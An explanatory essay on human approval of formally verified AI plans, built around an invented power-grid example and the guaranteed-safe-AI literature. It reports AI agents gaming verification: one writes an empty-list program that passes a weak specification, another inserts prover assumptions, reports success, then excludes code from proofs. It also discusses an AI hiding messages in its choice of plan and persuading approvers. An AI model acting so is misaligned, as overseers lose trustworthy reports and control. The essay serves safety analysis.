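# Human approval of formally verified AI plans as a safety layer

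## What a proof certificate covers and what the human is asked to approve

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers use it on computer chips, aircraft controllers and some operating systems. Some AI researchers have recently argued for extending it to the output of advanced AI. The AI could draw up its plans by an opaque process, but no plan would take effect until a program had confirmed a proof that its consequences stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave these proposals their name and most of their vocabulary in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that a clean test result covers only the cases somebody thought to try. They point out that ChatGPT's testers worked on it for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release.

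An operator who adopts such a scheme can also require a person to review and approve each proven plan before it is carried out. This seems prudent, but it is hard to say what the reviewer should look for, since every plan has already passed a stricter check than any person could perform by reading it.

### A day's plan for a power grid

Suppose an AI plans the next day's operation of a regional power grid. The plan lists which switches open and close, and when each battery charges and discharges. The grid company wants to avoid overloading any line. A line that carries more current than its rating heats up and sags, and protective equipment may cut it off, which shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. This example is invented, but *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists real-time power dispatch among the candidate applications for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention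 Agency (ARIA), a British funding body.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. For the grid, it contains the equations for how current divides among the lines, the capacity of each battery, and a forecast of demand and sunshine with the spread of likely errors. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the right level of detail depends on what the proof is about, so the model can leave out a great deal. A model for overloaded lines needs line ratings but not electricity prices. The model uses probabilities where data exist. Otherwise it can list possibilities without weighting them, and the proof then has to hold for every one. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle human behaviour this way. If a technician might answer an alarm after ten minutes or after forty, the model allows both.

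The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. In this example, it requires that the probability of any line exceeding its rating between one midnight and the next be at most 1 in 10,000. The specification can refer to what happens to the lines because there is a world model. Without one, it could only restrict the plan itself, for example by capping the number of switching operations per hour. Some specifications compare what happens under the AI's plan with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple's example limits the probability of an injury that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing.

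Someone has to decide whether a limit of 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. If every day's plan were exactly at that limit, the company should expect about one day with an overload in 27 years. The engineer on the evening shift cannot change the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want such limits to be set through collective deliberation.

### Hard to find, easy to check

The verifier is the program that checks whether a plan meets the safety specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing up to level 9, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability in the model never exceeds the bound. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves. For formal proofs, they think level 9 is enough because people can rely on a proof certificate,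 which is evidence that a small, trusted program can use to check the verifier's result.

The approach relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 times 97 works takes one multiplication. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain in *Provably Safe Systems* that proofs are similar. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, so the search can be enormous. Checking a valid proof only requires inspecting each step. The checker for Metamath, a language for machine-checked mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

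What would a certificate for the grid look like? One kind on Dalrymple's list, the barrier certificate, suits the case well. It is a function V that gives every possible state of the grid a number, zero or higher, and it has to satisfy three conditions:

- At the start of the day, V is at most 1/10,000.
- In every state with an overloaded line, V is at least 1.
- From any state, the average value of V one time step later is no higher than its value now.

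By the third condition, the average of V at the first overload, or at midnight if there is none, is still at most 1/10,000. At that moment, V is at least 1 in every run of the day that has an overload, and it is never negative in the other runs. So the share of runs with an overload is at most 1/10,000, which is the bound required by the specification.

Finding such a function may take a neural network and a great deal of computing, but checking it only requires testing three inequalities, with no information about where V came from. A real grid has far too many states to check one at a time, so the certificate would also have to include evidence that the third condition holds over whole regions of states. A hostile AI gains nothing by submitting a bad V, because it fails the test. Tegmark and Omohundro emphasize that people can validate the proof whatever the aims of the system that produced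 it.

A certified plan is one whose proof certificate a checker has found valid. If the grid behaves as the world model describes, the chance of an overloaded line tomorrow is at most 1 in 10,000. The certificate does not show whether the model matches the real grid, or whether overloads were the right thing to worry about.

In the evening the engineer opens a one-page summary. It has a short account of the switching operations, a chart of battery use, the bound of 1 in 10,000, a note that the certificate is valid, and an approve button. If she presses it, the plan runs at midnight. Sign-off is a human decision, before execution, to approve or refuse a certified plan.

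### Four decisions that share a word

People use "human approval" and "human in the loop" to mean several different things. The word "approve" is also applied to software. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the verifier must approve any output of the AI before it reaches the world. On the grid, there are four decisions to distinguish.

| Decision | What comes under review | Who decides, and when | What a "no" does |
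|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption audit | The world model and the safety specification | Grid specialists, before first use and after every change | They correct the model or the limit, for all later plans |
| Checking the proof | The proof certificate | The checker, once per plan | The plan never reaches the engineer |
| Deployment | The planning system as a whole | The company and its regulator, before first use and at renewal | The system does not run the grid |
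| Sign-off | One certified plan | The engineer on shift, every evening | The grid runs on a fallback plan for that day |

Checking the proof is the only part that normally needs no human judgement. People may want to read the checker's code, but they can do that once. Having an engineer go over the proof again at sign-off would waste her time.

The other three differ in how many plans they cover. An audit that catches a wrong line rating protects every plan from then on. A deployment decision covers plans that nobody has seen yet, since the AI will not write them until the day before. Sign-off covers a single day and has to be repeated every day of the year. Its advantage is that the engineer looks last, so she knows things about tomorrow that the auditors could not have known in the spring, such as that a crew is working near one of the lines or that a substation has been giving odd readings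 all week.

The mix-up matters because it lets everyone assume that someone else has checked. An engineer may approve a plan because of the audit, while the auditors may have accepted a doubtful forecast because they expected an engineer to review each plan.

### Where the proposals put people

The main proposals give people a lot of other work, but none requires a person to approve every plan. This pattern is fairly consistent over four years.

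This line of thought takes its name from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which proposes splitting up the work of an advanced AI so that no single system both plans and acts. Generative models write many competing plans, independent critics help to choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Plans have to be legible to the systems that execute them, so people may be able to read them too, and Drexler notes in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". This is about as close as the early literature comes to a veto on individual plans. Drexler's scheme has no proof certificates, so the critics are the main safeguard.

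David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, introduced proof into human approval of AI plans. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) describes a review process that gives stakeholders reports on a proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide, by something like a weighted vote, whether the policy is ready to deploy. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions in any situation, and he thought the top-level one might run for decades, so one vote would cover a very large number of later plans.

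The post does contain a discouraging remark about people evaluating plans. In a Q&A below the main text, davidad asks why one should bother with a formal specification when people already have informal ways of judging whether a plan will turn out well. He answers that people's informal ways of judging *outcomes* are buggy and inconsistent, and adds in brackets, "Let alone asking humans to evaluate plans!" He doesn't say why plans are worse, but presumably it is because people must first predict a plan's outcome and then judge it, and can make mistakes at both steps. The remark is weak evidence because it is an aside about human judgement used *in place of* a specification, whereas the grid engineer has both a specification and a proof.

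*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, describes an extra step between the proof and the execution. Before the solution, a trained network, is released, researchers examine it with the usual tools of AI safety, such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and interpretability (the study of a network's inner workings). Kolly and Segerie add that interpretability may not be essential if the verification works as intended, but that davidad expected at least one stakeholder to want some of it anyway.

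Tegmark and Omohundro go furthest in removing people from the moment of action. Secure hardware would check a proof before a drone flies or a DNA synthesiser runs, while people would still write the specification, with AI assistance. They argue partly that an advanced AI could probably persuade, bribe or blackmail individuals, and that a small group with great power becomes a target. A person who approves plans is also a target, but a much less valuable one if they can veto certified plans and cannot approve uncertified ones.

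Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA, which he says has largely superseded the 2022 post, centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that keeps an autonomous system within its specification. Version 1.1 gives people three roles: teams must audit the mathematical models, people use an interface to review proven guarantees and sample trajectories (simulated runs of the system), and groups of stakeholders make go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release or publication. The thesis also includes funding for work on verifying "a given action or plan", so the design covers certificates for single plans, but the human go/no-go decisions are for larger steps such as deployment.

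The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues ranks ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would give if it worked. At level 1, just above having no specification, a pool of human judges assesses the system from their general intuitions and preferences. At level 5, AI systems put together a specification from parts that people have audited. Using people to audit a written standard therefore ranks higher than using them to judge safety directly. The low rank of level 1 doesn't settle whether human sign-off on a verified plan is useful, because level 1 describes human judgement without any formal basis. An engineer who can only reject plans that have already passed verification might add some safety even if her judgement would be a poor substitute for the proof.

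In its first thesis, ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In version 2.0, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that ARIA gave this up as its main aim because AI had advanced faster than the programme expected and timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to modelling and verification tools, cancelled the technical area the money was meant for, and turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

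The new thesis bears more directly on human review than the old one. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann argues, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to understand and audit these with care. She also hopes people will be able to trust AI in fields that now need human oversight at every step. Requiring a signature on each plan would bring back the oversight that the programme is meant to make unnecessary. Approval could still have a place in one application she describes, certified decision support, which includes planning tools whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees. Somebody presumably accepts or rejects each recommendation, as our grid engineer does.

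Human sign-off on every plan is therefore an added layer. An operator, insurer or regulator might insist on it, but the designs do not depend on it, so it has to be justified by the problems it catches.

### Telling defective plans from sound ones

Here, a certified plan is defective if it would cause harm that the specification was meant to prevent or harm that the specification leaves out, and sound otherwise. A plan with a valid certificate might be defective because the grid model still holds an old rating for a line that has since been damaged.

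A reviewer's detection rate is the share of defective certified plans that she refuses, and her false rejection rate is the share of sound ones that she refuses. Rubber-stamping is approval that does not depend on whether the plan is defective, so the two rates are equal for a reviewer who does it.

A reviewer who refuses sound and defective plans at the same rate is a rubber stamp. The familiar kind approves everything, so both rates are zero. An engineer who refuses one plan in fifty for reasons unrelated to any defect is also rubber-stamping, but she is harder to spot. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 certified plans, ten of them defective, she refuses about 20 and appears conscientious. On average, though, 1 per cent of the plans she approves are defective, the same proportion as before her review. A colleague who refuses 2 per cent of the sound plans and 30 per cent of the defective ones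 lowers that proportion to roughly 0.7 per cent. He refuses only about three more plans in total, so counting refusals would not distinguish the two reviewers.

The value of sign-off therefore depends on whether, and by how much, the detection rate exceeds the false rejection rate among plans that already have a valid certificate. Reviewing these plans is harder than ordinary review because the checker has already rejected every plan without a valid proof against the model, leaving only defects that neither the model nor the specification exposes. An engineer who is good at spotting the usual mistakes in a switching plan may receive hardly any plans that contain them.

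## How a plan with a valid proof can still do harm

Safe operation of the grid depends on the world model, the specification, the readings of the grid's present state, the checker and the equipment that carries out the plan. If any of these is faulty, the engineer can receive a plan marked as valid that overloads a line or causes other damage. The expected harm from such plans is the residual risk, the only risk that catching errors at sign-off can reduce. How much sign-off can reduce it depends on where the faults are and whether a person could see them.

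The best evidence comes from verified software, because researchers have gone back to look for faults in it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that keep copies of data on several machines, each with machine-checked proofs about how the copies behave. They read the code, tested the systems with duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and similar problems, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the thin unverified code that connects the proven program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. In more than eight months of searching, they found none in the protocols at the core of the systems, whereas a year of bug reports from four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs.

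The proofs seem to have worked for what they covered, and the faults were at the boundaries of that coverage. Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from three research prototypes. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. A power grid probably has more of these boundaries than a database, since physical equipment carries out its plans.

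### A wrong world model

Suppose a line will overload tomorrow only if three solar farms all fall short of their forecasts at once. Each farm falls short on one day in 50. If the modellers treated the shortfalls as independent, the calculated chance of an overload is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 125,000, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. But the farms share a valley, and one bank of cloud can cover them all. The proof is still valid, but the true chance may be close to 1 in 50, or 200 times the limit.

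An engineer could catch this if she knew that the bound relied on independence and had a weather map. Her one-page summary contains neither.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs can only concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered whether the onboard software would run as designed. Nobody had proved anything about the physical landing.

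In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees is right whenever the temperature stays below 50. She calls this sound over-approximation, meaning that the model allows everything the real system might do and some things it would never do. For the solar farms, the modellers could drop the assumption that outputs are independent and allow any combination of outputs from zero to full sun. A plan proved safe against that model is also safe under the bank of cloud.

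The company would have to keep batteries idle in reserve for combinations that may never occur. A very cautious model might rule out every useful plan. Similarly, in Ammann's example from biology, a DNA screen cautious enough to stop every sequence that might help a virus enter human cells would also block some helpful gene therapies. Over-approximation also covers only the uncertainties that somebody thought to include. The modellers who multiplied the three chances together probably didn't notice that they were making an assumption.

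Ammann's other defence is a runtime monitor, a program that compares measurements with the model's predictions during the day and switches to a more conservative backup policy when they diverge. A monitor could detect output falling at all three farms together, which nobody could have observed the evening before. It helps only if the error appears in something the company measures, early enough for the backup to act. Dalrymple and colleagues add that switching the system off may not be safe, as when it is controlling a moving car, so the backup itself has to be trustworthy.

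Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids. She thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people.

### How small model errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a slightly unreliable model. They divide the plan's period into n steps and assume that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far.

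- The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε.
- In at least a share 1 − ε of those cases, it is also right at the second step, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)².
- Repeating this for all n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the model is never wrong.

If the model is right at every step, the real grid behaves like the modelled one and the proof applies. A plan proved safe over n steps is therefore safe on the real grid with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

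If ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, which divides a day into steps of about 86 seconds, then 0.9999 to the power 1,000 is about 0.905. A model that errs at most once in 10,000 steps therefore supports a guarantee of only about 90 per cent for the day, even if the proof rules out failure in the model completely. The grid's certificate allows a further 1 in 10,000, the figure on the engineer's summary, but the allowance for model error is about 950 times as large.

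The 90 per cent is a lower bound. The real figure could be much higher, since many model errors do no harm. A wrong prediction for a half-empty line, for example, causes no overload. But the bound is hard to raise, because cutting the allowance for model error to 1 in 10,000 as well would require an ε of about 1 in 10 million. By a statistical rule of thumb, N trials without an error support an error rate below about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty faultless days would therefore support ε = 0.0001, if the steps are independent and conditions stay the same. On the same assumptions, supporting 1 in 10 million would take about 82 faultless years.

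Dickson expects trustworthy guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that even short guarantees would be useful, and describes a design with two controllers. An advanced controller runs as long as a simpler, more conservative one could still bring the system back to safety. The proof only has to cover the next few steps, and if it fails, the simpler controller takes over.

The bound for two steps is 99.98 per cent, but a day contains 500 such pairs, and multiplying their bounds gives 90 per cent again. Short proofs help only if a new measurement or a backup interrupts an error before it does harm. Short plans are also hard to sign off, because an engineer can't sensibly approve a new one every three minutes. A company that wants a signature therefore needs longer plans, for which the bound is lower.

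### What the specification leaves out

The specification has no clause about keeping people supplied, so a total blackout satisfies it. A grid with every switch open carries no current, and none of its lines can overload. Any engineer would reject that plan at a glance, but she might miss the harm in a plan that protects a line by cutting off one street for 40 minutes in the evening, when a resident of that street depends on a home ventilator. To notice it, she would need a list of the customers who lose power and some idea of what they use it for.

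AI systems already exploit gaps like this. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a language model that had to write a program to sort a list of numbers and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the input and occurred once in the result. The model wrote a program that always returns an empty list. The proof checker accepted it because an empty list counts as ordered and, for every number, both sides of the other condition are false.

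Faulty specifications are common when AI writes them. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 real software problems and had it write a formal specification for each before solving it. They report that 56 per cent of the specifications passed their audit, but also that 51 per cent failed on solved problems and 92 per cent on unsolved ones. The failure rates imply that fewer than half passed, so the figures may rest on different counts, but either way roughly half of the specifications were faulty. The faulty ones usually constrained only part of the required behaviour. Supplying correct specifications raised the share of problems solved from 85 to 95 per cent, whereas specifications that the model wrote itself brought no gain.

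Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models a task description and a program, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification, but some wrong programs passed. Some specifications were too weak to expose the error, and others reproduced the program's mistake. A grid company that lets its planning AI draft specifications from its own past plans would risk reproducing the mistakes in those plans.

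A valid certificate may prove very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified programs. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the samples on one benchmark, but only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately defined specification. They caution that this measures the form of the proofs, and that a proof without such a link can still be meaningful. In their own system, which enforces the link, 11 to 15 per cent of verified programs still failed hidden tests.

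These rates come from programming tasks and don't carry over to a grid, where specialists would presumably audit the specification. But careful people miss omissions too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial specification errors that had survived for years in verified code despite code review and coverage checks. In another study, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of a verified system to disable its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. The developers already knew that the specification left this out, and they disagreed that it was a bug. A reviewer can only find an omission if she knows what the users expect.

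Running the system can expose omissions that reading does not. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software, and a prover established 49,280 separate facts about it. In one component for encrypted connections, an agent had swapped two fields used to derive the session keys. Nobody had specified their order, so every proof still succeeded. The mistake appeared when the component exchanged its first encrypted packet with an independently written program.

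Ammann argues that a specification only has to set out the states to avoid in one context, rather than define safety as a whole, in a text that different people can audit and AI tools can search for surprising consequences. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) separates a gap in the requirements from a gap in the model, and argues that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either is closed. Both positions can be right, because auditors can narrow a gap without being able to prove that it is closed. Sign-off might catch some of what is left.

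### Stale data about the present state

The AI may compute tomorrow's plan from battery readings taken at 4 p.m. By midnight, a hot evening may have drained one battery further than the model allowed for.

The barrier certificate described earlier required its function V to be at most 1/10,000 at the start of the day. When the real starting state breaks that condition, the other two conditions still hold, so the proof still bounds the chance of an overload, but the bound is now the value of V in that state. If that value is 0.003, the chance of an overload could be as high as 3 in 1,000, thirty times the figure the engineer approved.

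The engineer could notice the problem if her summary showed the assumed battery levels beside the live ones. A program could catch it faster by calculating V from the midnight readings and stopping the plan if the result is too high. She is most useful when no sensor reports the change, for example when a repair crew calls to say a line must stay out of service overnight.

Dickson objects that such guarantees require detailed and complete data on starting conditions. Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs complete data. If the model allows a range of starting states, the real state only has to fall within that range. The company then has less to measure, but somebody still has to check that the grid is within the range. *Igloo* (2020), which presents a method for verifying distributed systems, has a similar limit. The proofs in its case study assume that each machine starts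 with the right identity and network address. People usually check such settings outside the proof, with scripts or by hand.

### Differences between the certified plan and the executed one

Suppose a plan lists its switching times in universal time, but a controller at one substation reads them as local summer time, so the batteries there start discharging an hour early. The grid then doesn't follow the plan, even though the certificate is valid and the engineer's summary is correct.

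Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were where proven code interacts with its surroundings. One system accepted duplicate network messages and reapplied old updates over newer ones. On a grid, a delayed copy of an order to close a switch could undo a later order to open it, and a reviewer would not discover this by reading the plan, however carefully.

Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine described in a proof is the machine in front of them. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system and show that nobody has altered it since, provided the hardware is trustworthy too. Similarly, each controller could reject any plan file that doesn't match the certified one. This would stop someone from substituting another plan, but the controller with the wrong time zone would accept the genuine file and still misread it.

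Ma and colleagues had a similar problem with software. Their proofs are about code written in a verifier's language, while the working program is in Python, and they write that no formal guarantee can establish that the two correspond. They use large numbers of tests and AI auditors instead. On the grid, the equivalent would be comparing the certified plan with the commands as the controllers interpreted them. A reviewer could do this in principle, but comparing thousands of commands would require a program.

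### Faults in the checker

One of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues report made a verification tool pass every program, including obviously incorrect ones. A script ran the verifier and read its output. When the prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual count of errors, followed by a message about the crash. The script stopped reading after the count, found no errors and reported success. Running out of memory could trigger this. If the same thing happened on the grid at eleven at night, the engineer would see the usual note that the certificate is valid.

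A checker of a few hundred lines is less likely to contain mistakes, but the scripts around it can still have bugs. All the critical tool bugs in the study were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which AI agents built verified checkers, similarly concludes that a verified checker can still print the wrong verdict, so the step that reports the result needs verification too.

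An AI can also reduce what the checker has to verify. One of Philipp's agents could not prove some facts about a cryptographic component, so it inserted commands that made the prover assume them, and reported success. Human review caught this. After Philipp forbade the practice, the agent began to exclude parts of the code from the proof instead. The discovery of the inserted commands is encouraging evidence for human review, but the reviewer was looking at what the proof assumed. Someone who read only a summary of the finished component would probably have missed them.

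To notice a fault in the checker, the grid engineer would need a list of everything the certificate assumes without proof, or a verdict from a second checker written by different people. Fonseca and colleagues also recommend sanity checks that should fail. For example, the company could submit a deliberately false certificate every evening. If the checker accepted it, nobody should trust its verdict on the real plan.

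### Several plans that do harm together

Suppose two regional grids import power through the same link, which is rated at 500 megawatts. Each region's plan draws 300 megawatts at seven in the evening, and each region's model allows up to 150 for the neighbour, based on past use. Each proof therefore covers a flow of up to 450 megawatts, but the real flow is 600. Refusing either plan would prevent the overload, but neither of the engineers reviewing the plans has a reason to refuse unless she sees the other region's plan or the total planned flow on the link.

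Small risks add up in the same way. If 50 regions each run a plan at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance of an overload somewhere could be about 1 in 200 each day, or roughly two overloads a year. Nobody has approved that total risk, because each engineer approves only a small part of it.

A plan can also conflict with later plans. If the specification covers nothing after midnight, a plan might empty every battery by then and leave no safe plan for the following day. The engineer could see this on her chart of battery use if she thought to look at the last hour.

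Dalrymple and colleagues describe a remedy in which engineers split the proof about a whole system into obligations for its parts, with contracts that state what each part's proof can assume about the other parts. For example, a contract could limit each of the two regions to drawing 250 megawatts. The contract would waste capacity whenever one region needed less than its share, and it would cover only the interactions that someone had written into it.

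### The choice among permitted plans

A specification usually permits many plans. If eight batteries can discharge one after another in any order without endangering a power line, there are 40,320 permitted orders, and the AI chooses one. If the AI has an aim its operators don't share, it can choose the order that best serves that aim, and the plan will still pass verification.

Powerful optimisation makes any gap in the specification more serious. Dalrymple and colleagues refer to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A specification that matches safety well enough for ordinary plans may fail for the plans that a powerful optimiser finds, so the specification may have to be very accurate.

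The choice of plan can also carry information. Ammann discusses the worry that a highly intelligent AI could use steganography, hiding messages in innocent-looking material, to smuggle dangerous effects into verified solutions. A choice among k plans can carry at most log₂ k bits, or about 15 bits a night for 40,320 orders. A reviewer who reads one plan can't tell whether its order carries a message.

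Ammann replies that the AI should also have to prove that the solution is unique. If exactly one plan meets the requirements, the AI can only submit it or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. A weaker version caps the entropy of the choice, which measures in bits how unpredictable the choice is. For the grid, the specification could require the cheapest safe plan and break ties by battery number. The proof would then have to show that every other plan is unsafe, more expensive or lower in the tie-breaking order, which is likely to be much harder than proving that one plan is safe.

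A uniqueness proof is a good defense against hidden messages because it leaves the AI no choice of plans in which to encode them, but it doesn't fix a flawed specification. If the cheapest plan cuts off the street with the ventilator, that is the only plan the AI can submit. Without a uniqueness proof, people might still detect a bias over time, such as always using one supplier's batteries the most. They would need records of many plans and the alternatives to each, so periodic audits are better suited to this than an engineer reviewing a single plan.

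### What a reviewer would need to see

These answers are for an attentive reviewer with enough time. How often a real one would succeed is a separate matter.

| Source of harm | Case on the grid | Could a reviewer notice? | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong world model | One bank of cloud covers three solar farms treated as independent | Yes | The assumptions behind the bound, and a weather map |
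| Omission in the specification | A street with a home ventilator loses power | Yes | The plan's effects outside the specification, such as who loses supply |
| Stale data | A battery is emptier than the plan assumes | Yes, though a program is faster where sensors exist | Live readings beside the assumed ones, and reports from crews |
| Executed plan differs from certified plan | A controller reads the times in the wrong time zone | Not from the plan | The commands as the controllers interpreted them |
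| Bug in the checker | A script reports a crash as a valid certificate | Rarely from the plan | Unproved assumptions, a second checker's verdict, and the result for a false certificate |
| Several plans together | Two regions overload a shared link | Not from one plan | The neighbour's plan, or the total flow |
| Choice among permitted plans | The AI picks one of 40,320 battery orders | A bias, over many plans; a hidden message, almost certainly not | Past choices and their alternatives, or a proof of uniqueness |

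## What a reviewer can understand of a certified plan

A grid company could put most of the information in that table on the engineer's screen. She would still have to understand it. There are four things about a certified plan that a reviewer might try to understand:

- the proof
- the specification
- the assumptions in the world model
- the consequences, meaning everything that will happen on the real grid if the plan runs

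Sign-off depends mainly on the plan's consequences, because a plan is defective only if it would do harm. The engineer also needs a working knowledge of the specification and the assumptions, so that she can work out what the proof has left unchecked. The consequences are new every night, but the specification and assumptions hardly change, so auditors can spend weeks on them, and ARIA's latest thesis emphasizes them.

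### Does anyone need to read the proof?

The highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier scale requires a proof short enough for people to read, understand and check. They write in a footnote that a formal proof doesn't have to meet this requirement, since people only have to understand the code of the small program that checks the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that people don't need to understand the proofs, but they give two different answers about what people do need to understand. In the first, they concede that people could not realistically understand proofs about systems as complicated as large language models, and say that people need to understand only "the specs and the proof verifier". In the next, they say that people need to understand only the verifier's code.

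The first answer is better. A reviewer who understands a 300-line checker has good reason to believe that tomorrow's plan meets the specification in the world model. But she does not yet have a reason to believe that the specification is good. For example, the blackout plan described earlier would pass a checker she had read line by line.

Readable proofs might still be worth having because they show what the argument assumes. For example, a step that multiplies the shortfall probabilities of three solar farms shows that the proof assumes the shortfalls are independent. If a proof that no power line overloads never uses the demand forecast, the reader should wonder whether the plan supplies any power at all. But a program can list the assumptions a proof uses, so reviewers mostly need that list to be readable, not the whole proof. Requiring short proofs would also rule out any plan whose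 only known proof is long, and proofs about a whole grid probably are long.

Cautious assumptions are safer, and they are often easier to audit. A reviewer can understand "Each solar farm may produce anything from nothing to full output" in a few seconds. A learned model of how cloud moves across the valley might be more accurate, but few people could identify its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for human behaviour, which they doubt any model could capture both interpretably and very accurately.

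### A formula that readers get wrong

Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including "always", "eventually", "until" and "after", which here means "in the next step".

Say the company calls a line hot when it carries more than 90 per cent of its rating, and wants a hot line to have cooled down a quarter of an hour later. The world model moves in steps of five minutes. Somebody writes this rule:

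`hot => after(after(after(not hot)))`

The arrow means "if ... then", and each "after" moves one step ahead. An LTL formula applies only to the first moment of a run unless an operator extends it, so this rule means "if the line is hot at midnight, it is not hot at 00:15". It is easy to misread as "whenever the line is hot, it is no longer hot 15 minutes later". If the line is cool at midnight, the rule holds whatever happens later, even if the plan keeps the line hot from five until nine in the evening.

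In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people what a formula with this structure meant, using a red light instead of a power line. Eight answers from a class of 57 students wrongly described it as a standing rule, as did four from a later group of 11 and four from researchers who had used LTL before. The study included 29 researchers, but each saw only three of the five reading questions, so about 17 of them would have seen this one.

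Across all the reading questions, the two student groups got 23 and 24 per cent of their answers wrong, and the researchers 15 per cent. When Greenman and colleagues gave an English sentence and asked for the formula, the error rates rose to 47 per cent for both student groups and 28 per cent for the researchers. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". In a review, the writer can forget the word and the reader can supply it without noticing, so they would agree about what the rule means while the verifier checked a different rule.

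The study grew out of a similar incident. Two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither he nor an audience with some knowledge of the logic noticed.

Some misreadings do less damage because they make the specification seem weaker than it is. About half of the 57 students missed that "A until B" requires B to happen at some point. If the grid's specification requires a battery to hold its reserve until the backup generator starts, it also requires the generator to start. An engineer who misses this may waste time worrying that the generator will never start. Reading in an "always" that isn't there makes the specification seem stronger than it is, so the reader may not check the evening at all.

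Correcting the formula doesn't remove every surprise:

`always(hot => after(after(after(not hot))))`

This is the standing rule the company wanted, but it also allows a line to keep alternating between three hot steps and three cool ones, which adds up to 12 hot hours a day. An engineer could translate the formula perfectly and never think of that pattern. Greenman and colleagues suspect that readers of another formula would have made fewer errors if they had also been asked for one run that satisfies it and one that doesn't. Trying to construct a bad evening that satisfies the rule is a good way to find out what it permits.

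### Judging whether a specification is good enough

Auditing a formula is harder than translating it, because an auditor has to decide whether *every* plan that meets the specification would be acceptable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on this task using a simulated game of capture the flag.

Participants saw the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's plans, written in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL. They chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plans meet the specification but lose. Each person judged 30 specifications, after practice questions with feedback, and earned money for every correct answer.

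Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would be expected to score about 50 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because someone who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason got no credit. But their errors also leaned towards approval, as they were right about most of the valid specifications and wrong about most of those that allowed the blue team to lose.

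Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor who did this on the grid would think of a sensible plan that meets the specification and conclude that the specification is sensible.

The notation was probably not the main obstacle. Some questions presented the specification as a formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The specifications were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Thinking through everything a rule permits seems to be hard, however the rule is written.

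Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was modest, at about 0.28. The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so in their right and wrong answers. A grid company therefore couldn't tell good audits from bad ones by asking the auditors how sure they were.

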